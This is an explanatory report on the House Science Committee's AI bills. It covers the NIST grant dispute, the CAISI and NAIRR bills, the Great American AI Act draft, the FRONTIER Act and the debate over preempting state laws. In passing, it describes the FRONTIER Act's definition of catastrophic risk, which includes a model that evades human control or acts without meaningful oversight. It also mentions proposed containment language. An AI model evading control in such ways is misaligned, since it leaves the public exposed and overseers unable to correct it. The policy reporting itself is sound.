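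The members supported NIST's work on AI but had a low opinion of the research it was about to fund. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from experts. Researchers in the field disagreed about its scope and even its definitions. The members wanted NIST to award the money transparently and hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they were also worried about invalid evaluation methods and about research hidden by corporate secrecy.

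*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that NIST staff told the committee on 2 November that the agency intended to fund two outside groups. Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, said there was no sign of a competition or a public notice. Committee staff grew more concerned when NIST didn't mention the plans at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The letter's footnotes cited, as an example of poor practice, a report by the think tank RAND on AI and biological threats, which had not gone through academic peer review. RAND did not respond to questions about a partnership with NIST.

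The demand for competition is hard to fault, because public money was at stake and a new institute that picked its first partners privately would have had trouble presenting itself as neutral. Peer review is harder to apply to AI safety, because a model may be out of date before reviewers finish with a paper about it. The signers accepted that developing good tests of trustworthiness across successive generations of language models "could itself take years," and they told NIST not to rush.

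Lawmakers asked for a briefing on how the institute would award and use its funds. Nearly two weeks later, they still said NIST had failed to provide information on the award process, according to *Lawmakers Push NIST for Transparency in AI Research Funding* (Riotta, 2023).

Some of the signers continued to support the institute after the dispute. In February 2024, Stevens and Obernolte led a letter asking the House Appropriations Committee for an additional $10 million to establish it. The Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024) lists Lofgren, Lieu and two Republicans, Jim Baird and Tom Kean, among the other signers. Lucas, Collins and Foushee are not on the list.

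### Democrats' unanswered requests

Since 2025, most of Lofgren's letters to the Republican administration have had no Republican signatures. In letters of 16 October 2026, she complained that the Commerce and Energy Departments were ignoring her. She told Commerce Secretary Lutnick that his department, which includes NIST, had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years and had not produced "a single responsive document, communication, or record."

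That account comes from one side and covers all her requests to the department, not only those about AI. Still, a department can ignore a ranking member with few immediate consequences, because she cannot follow up with a subpoena. The 2023 letter, by contrast, had the support of the full committee's chair.

Lofgren gave both departments until 6 November to respond, three days after the midterm elections. She warned the Energy Department that refusing to cooperate would not block the committee's oversight "permanently," according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026).

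By the deadline, Democrats had won the House. Six days later, she instructed more than 30 recipients to preserve records. She told the private recipients that failing to preserve them might count as "deliberate obstruction" of Congress, House Science Committee Democrats reported. The recipients include a rare-earth company and the climate scientists John Christy and Judith Curry, so the investigations go well beyond AI.

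## How AI bills move through the full committee

Any member of the House can introduce an AI bill. The Speaker, advised by the House parliamentarian, refers it to committees by subject, so how sponsors write a bill largely determines which committees handle it. A bill that gives NIST or NSF a new program normally goes to the full committee alone. GovInfo's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the official entry for Obernolte's CAISI bill, lists no other committee. Broader bills can go to many committees. An AI bill that Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced in September 2025 went to the full committee and 11 others, according to Congress.wiki, an unofficial bill tracker.

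The full committee's chair does not have to hold a hearing or send a bill to the subcommittee, and in recent years the full committee has usually done the markup itself. It marked up the AI bills of 2024 and 2026, and House Science Committee Republicans list a full committee markup even for a bill renewing the federal earthquake program. One exception was a bill to expand NSF, which the subcommittee marked up in May 2021.

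At a markup, sponsors often use an amendment in the nature of a substitute to replace a bill's entire text with a revised version. Members can also offer an amendment, argue for it and withdraw it before a vote, which lets them publicize an idea without risking defeat.

After a committee approves a bill, the majority's leaders decide whether the House will vote on it. If they expect little opposition, they usually bring it up under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority to pass the bill. The Senate must pass the same text before it can go to the president. Most bills never become law, and many of those that do are passed as part of a larger bill that Congress considers essential.

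### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Johnson and Lucas's National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act took that route. It required NIST to support research and standards for trustworthy AI and to write a voluntary risk framework within two years. The framework, which NIST published in January 2023, explains how organizations can identify, measure and reduce the risks of the AI systems they build or use.

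The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed NSF to fund AI research and education, including a network of research institutes, most of them at universities. It also directed NSF and OSTP to set up a task force to plan the shared computing resource that became NAIRR. It authorized about $390 million for NIST's AI work and $4.8 billion for NSF's over five years.

Congress passed the act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021, the annual bill that sets military policy, rather than as a separate law. President Trump vetoed the defense bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, two days before its term ended. Johnson had introduced her bill only the previous March, so on its own it could easily have run out of time.

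Much of the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 came from the full committee. It included a version of the NSF bill that the subcommittee had marked up in 2021 and a NIST bill that Stevens had introduced as the subcommittee's chair. The law directed NIST to expand its AI research and standards work. It also established a directorate at NSF to turn research into usable technology, with AI among its priorities.

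An authorization does not guarantee funding. The CHIPS and Science Act authorized about $15.6 billion for NSF in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

### The 2024 bills that stalled

On 11 September 2024 the full committee approved nine bipartisan AI bills. One, the CREATE AI Act, would have made NAIRR permanent. NSF had planned the NAIRR pilot to last two years, according to Axios' *House Science Committee AI bills* (2024). Another, Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Both passed by voice vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, so members' individual votes were not recorded.

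Two weeks later the committee approved two more AI bills, one on the Energy Department's AI work and one on AI incidents. The second would direct NIST to update its national database of software vulnerabilities and to support voluntary reporting of AI safety and security incidents. Obernolte, a cosponsor, promised to push for time on the House floor late in the session, according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024).

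Obernolte's bill on the institute went no further than the committee's approval, the last action listed in Congress Docket's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), an unofficial tracker's entry. It isn't clear who, if anyone, blocked it. Opposition on the committee is an unlikely explanation, since the bills had sponsors from both parties and Lofgren later said the NAIRR bill had been "ready for the finish line."

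But the committee voted eight weeks before the presidential election and less than four months before the end of the Congress, which left little time for the bills to pass the House and Senate. Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, won the election. Republican leaders may have seen little reason to write an institute created under Biden into law just before Trump took office.

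Obernolte's 2026 version has a slightly different purpose. The 2024 bill's official title referred to evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, while the 2026 title refers only to their research, development and evaluation. The Trump administration had by then removed "safety" from the center's name, and the change in the bill probably made it easier for Republicans to support.

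### The markup of 25 June 2026

The full committee took up ten AI bills on 25 June 2026 and approved them all. The AI Security and Innovation Act, Obernolte's new CAISI bill, passed 29–0. It would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would study powerful AI systems, help write voluntary standards and track foreign AI risks. Its tests would be voluntary for companies, and the center would have no power to regulate them, according to Modern Action, a website that summarizes legislation.

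Members voted by voice to expand the center's work. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, added standards for AI agents, and Foushee added research on explaining how models reach their results. An amendment from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, would have the center assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

Funding was harder to settle. The bill's $20 million a year would total $120 million over fiscal 2027 through 2032, while the $100 million a year in Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have totaled $600 million. Roll Call reported that he called the lower figure "insufficient" for the center's many responsibilities but said nobody could yet know the right amount. He expected to have a better idea when the bill was ready for the House floor.

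Babin said in his opening statement that the funding should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed, but he didn't want the committee to endanger the bill's "future progress." He seems to have worried that a large amount would lose the bill support later. Even $20 million would be at least double what the center received for 2026.

The CREATE AI Act also passed 29–0. Obernolte took over the bill from Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who has since left Congress. He argued that as training a model takes more computing power, only large companies may be able to do advanced research, and they may do it "behind closed doors." NAIRR is meant to keep universities involved.

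Five of the other bills would have NIST work on preparing federal data for AI training, documenting models, tracing the origin of digital content, collecting reports of AI flaws, and measuring data centers' energy and water use. The remaining three mostly concern AI education and training at NSF. Only two members, both Republicans, voted against any of the ten bills. Mike Kennedy of Utah opposed a bill on AI literacy in schools, and Daniel Webster of Florida opposed the data center bill. Neither explained his vote at the markup.

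Members disagreed on some points despite the near-unanimous votes. Two Democratic amendments to an NSF education bill failed on recorded votes, according to House Science Committee Republicans. Foushee proposed writing into law ExpandAI, an NSF program that helps more kinds of colleges do AI research. The committee had approved a bill with a similar aim by voice vote in 2024. Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposed up to eight AI centers at community colleges and technical schools, an idea also included in a draft Obernolte had published three weeks earlier.

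Luz Rivas had planned an amendment on how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities, but she didn't offer it. "The majority threatened to pull the bill if I even offered this amendment," she told the committee, adding that she didn't know whether the decision came from Babin or his staff. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate," but that members should not assume the committee would consider or adopt an idea just because someone offered it. His reply, as Roll Call quoted it, didn't deny the threat. If Rivas is right, part of the bipartisanship came from keeping a contentious subject out of the debate.

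### Where the committee's reach ends

The June bills mostly create research programs, training and voluntary standards. Babin told members that the committee was "very familiar with" voluntary standards. The committee uses them partly by preference and partly because of its jurisdiction. It can tell NIST to write a guide to testing AI models, but a law that makes companies follow the guide will normally involve the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which covers interstate commerce and consumer protection.

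Obernolte belongs to both committees. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sit on Energy and Commerce's subcommittee for commerce, manufacturing and trade, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, but neither has a leadership post on that committee. Obernolte can support AI research or testing through the Science Committee, where he chairs a subcommittee, but he needs Energy and Commerce to impose rules on companies.

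LawAI, a legal research group, reports that he tried for months to find a Democratic partner for such rules before reaching an agreement with Trahan. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, joined by Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters and Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin.

The draft combined the committee's usual programs, including NAIRR, AI education and a version of the CAISI bill, with binding rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the CAISI provisions to a separate bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish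 how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

CAISI would have been much more powerful under the draft than under the bill the committee approved. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), authorizes $100 million a year for three years, the same annual amount as Obernolte's withdrawn amendment. It would let the center charge fees to large developers and the outside organizations that audit them. The center would license those auditors, review their findings and refer possible violations to the attorney general. The case for $100 million is somewhat weaker without these duties, though Obernolte still thought $20 million was too little.

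### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced the rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and divides developers into three tiers. Developers must meet the duties of their own tier and those of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

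| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verification organization for continuing assessments |

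The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways: the model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

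If the danger is imminent, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding of danger. The company could demand a fast hearing and go to court. Breaking an order could cost the company $10 million a day.

The bill would limit the government as well as companies, because no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That may appeal to people who worry about improvised federal action. LawAI, writing about the June draft, criticized a recent government response that relied on laws never designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process.

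The July bill also shifted power away from the part of government that the full committee knows best. The draft had put CAISI in charge of licensing auditors, but the FRONTIER Act gives that job to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Under the draft, CAISI would have reported each year to the full committee and the Senate's commerce committee. The July bill instead calls for annual reports on the auditing market to the Senate committee and Energy and Commerce. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill first to Energy and Commerce and also to the full committee.

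### The argument over preemption

Both proposals would preempt some state AI laws. The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office said this would override a California law requiring summaries of training data. The office described frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized," because state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call pointed out that the draft didn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

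The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate the use of AI. California's law on training data would probably survive. But the summary from Trahan's office mentions no end date for the preemption, which the June draft had limited to three years.

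In November 2025, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state ones. An attempt to add a ten-year block on state AI laws to that year's defense bill failed after some Republicans joined the opposition (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state laws will take a bipartisan compromise.

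The sponsors argue that a company training one model for the whole country should answer to one set of safety rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Franklin says the bill covers only a handful of companies and spares startups. Subramanyam called it "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could pass in this Congress.

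Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake." He argued that the June draft would turn today's minimum protections into the maximum, and that states have acted when Congress hasn't. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state laws.

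The FRONTIER Act partly answers Steinhauser's objection, because it would override fewer laws and add a federal power to stop a dangerous model. Carson's objection is harder to answer. The bill would let the under secretary raise the thresholds for coverage, which would exempt more developers, but its summary mentions no power to lower them. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress might have to amend the law. That could be slow, given that the House has been trying to authorize a small voluntary testing center since 2024.

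### Bills still pending in December 2026

None of the ten June bills appears to have become law. On 25 November, *Jay Obernolte*, a profile by the American Institute of Physics, still listed the committee's approval in June as the latest step for two of them, presumably his CAISI and NAIRR bills. The other eight don't appear to have reached a vote of the whole House either.

The Great American AI Act remains a draft. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam was pushing in August for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act. He also wanted to add language on containing AI models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. In early September, LegiScan still listed the July referral as the FRONTIER Act's last action, and no markup appears to have followed.

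The annual defense bill is the most obvious way to enact any of the stalled AI bills. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal 2027, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is unclear whether the final text will include any of them. Research programs and voluntary standards have a better chance than preemption, which some Republicans opposed adding to the defense bill in 2025.

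Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 expires. Its sponsors can introduce it again, but it gets a new number and the committees have to start over. Reintroducing Obernolte's CAISI bill would be a third attempt, and he would be making it as a member of the minority.
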